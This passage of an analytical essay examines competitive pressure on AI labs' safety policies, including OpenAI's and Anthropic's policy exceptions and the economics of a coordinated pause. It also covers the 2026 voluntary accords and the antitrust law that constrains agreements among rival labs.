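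OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the overall risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The exception is therefore narrower than a promise to match any competitor, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI's leadership give up its power to override its safety advisory group.

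Both companies' exceptions rest on the idea that one lab's caution achieves little if another lab is already creating the same danger. This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, because a second unprotected model may not make a crime much more likely if the criminal can get the same help from a rival's model. The idea is a poor argument about loss of control, because each lab can have its own accident. If one lab has a 5% chance of losing control of its system, adding a second lab with the same independent chance raises the probability of at least one accident to almost 10%.

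The exceptions could also let the least careful developer set the safety standard for every lab, as in Polborn's model. That developer could be much smaller than the two labs that earn most of the revenue. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades from the Future of Life Institute, and together they have a small share of sales.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that Anthropic changed its policy because competition had made its promise to stop a liability. Anthropic was not short of money, having raised $30 billion in the month it revised the policy and announced another $65 billion in May. The timing supports the view that fear of falling behind is the main obstacle to caution at the largest labs.

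Reasons other than competition could also explain Anthropic's change of policy. Anthropic also said that the science of testing models was not advanced enough to show clearly when a model had crossed one of the company's thresholds, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. A company can honestly decide that a rule it wrote in 2023 no longer makes sense. The new policy also added regular public risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with committing to outside audits.

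Critics had also objected to changes made before the 2026 revision. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, describes an argument that Anthropic had quietly dropped commitments to plan for pauses, to define the next level of safeguards before training models that needed the current one, and to keep strong protection against insiders. If that account is right, Anthropic was loosening its policy while it was still much smaller than OpenAI, so a company doesn't have to be the market leader to loosen its commitments.

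According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. The reward was a large new customer, and this change is harder to attribute to uncertainty about how to test models.

### Whether a few labs can agree to wait

An agreement to pause together might help all the labs if each fears falling behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute notes that these offers depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. No lab has offered to pause before the others. The proposals also don't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

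Mowshowitz finds the same condition in Anthropic's filing. The company is willing to let outside evaluators work inside it whether or not other labs do the same, but it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide agreement. This position is consistent with a coordination game, but also with a lab wanting credit for supporting a pause it never expected to happen.

Economists have studied how companies keep agreements mostly in order to understand price-fixing, where fewer firms usually make cooperation easier. Suppose *n* equal labs agree to hold back a dangerous product, and each earns an equal share of the industry's profit as long as the agreement lasts. A lab that cheats gets the whole profit until its rivals find out and respond. After that, competition eliminates everyone's profit. Keeping the agreement pays if

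*δ*^*T* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

where *δ* is the value today of a dollar received in a year's time, and *T* is how many years the cheater's head start lasts. The table gives the longest head start that an agreement can survive if *δ* is 0.9.

| Number of labs | Longest head start |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 3.8 years |
| 5 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 1 year |

When there are fewer labs, each has a larger share of the profit to lose and less to gain by cheating. Detecting cheating faster also helps agreements hold, which is a good reason to place evaluators inside labs. But if a short head start let the cheater win the market permanently, *T* would in effect be infinite and no agreement would hold, even between two labs. Concentration makes agreement easier in an ordinary market but may not help in the last stages of a race.

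The US government has tried to bring labs together through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists six companies that have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

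Because there are so few leading American companies, six signatures were enough to cover the main supplier of AI chips and all five large labs, including xAI, which had not even answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The timetable is less helpful, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due and can initially negotiate the terms of the audit without them. An auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies do.

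The accord could also make safety investment easier to compare. If every company must have an internal safety team, someone will have to define what counts as one. Auditors could then report each team's size and compute in the same way at all six companies. However, a voluntary agreement about internal controls does not commit any company to delay a dangerous model.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a wider membership and weaker terms. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. The agreement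 could not give a cautious lab much assurance while two of its largest competitors stayed outside it.

Competition law is a further obstacle, because a promise among rivals to delay their products looks much like an agreement to restrict output. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private party that wins a case can collect three times its losses. Good intentions are not a complete defense. An engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 and would not accept that competition itself was the danger.

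This strictness has a purpose because companies can also cooperate to do less for the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay devices that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the technology was available. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. A few AI labs could likewise agree on a low common standard and present it as responsible practice.

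The legal risk depends on what the labs agree to do. Sharing research on how to detect deception in models, or warning one another about an attack, would rarely raise prices or keep a product from customers. US law also reduces the damages companies can owe over joint research if they notify the authorities in advance. An agreement on release dates between Anthropic and OpenAI, the two market leaders, would be much riskier.

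Encouragement from officials does not by itself make such an agreement legal, as the Supreme Court ruled in a 1940 price-fixing case against American oil companies. The labs would face less legal risk if a government set the limit itself, because each could follow the same rule without making an agreement with its rivals. Customers could complain to the government if the rule was too strict.
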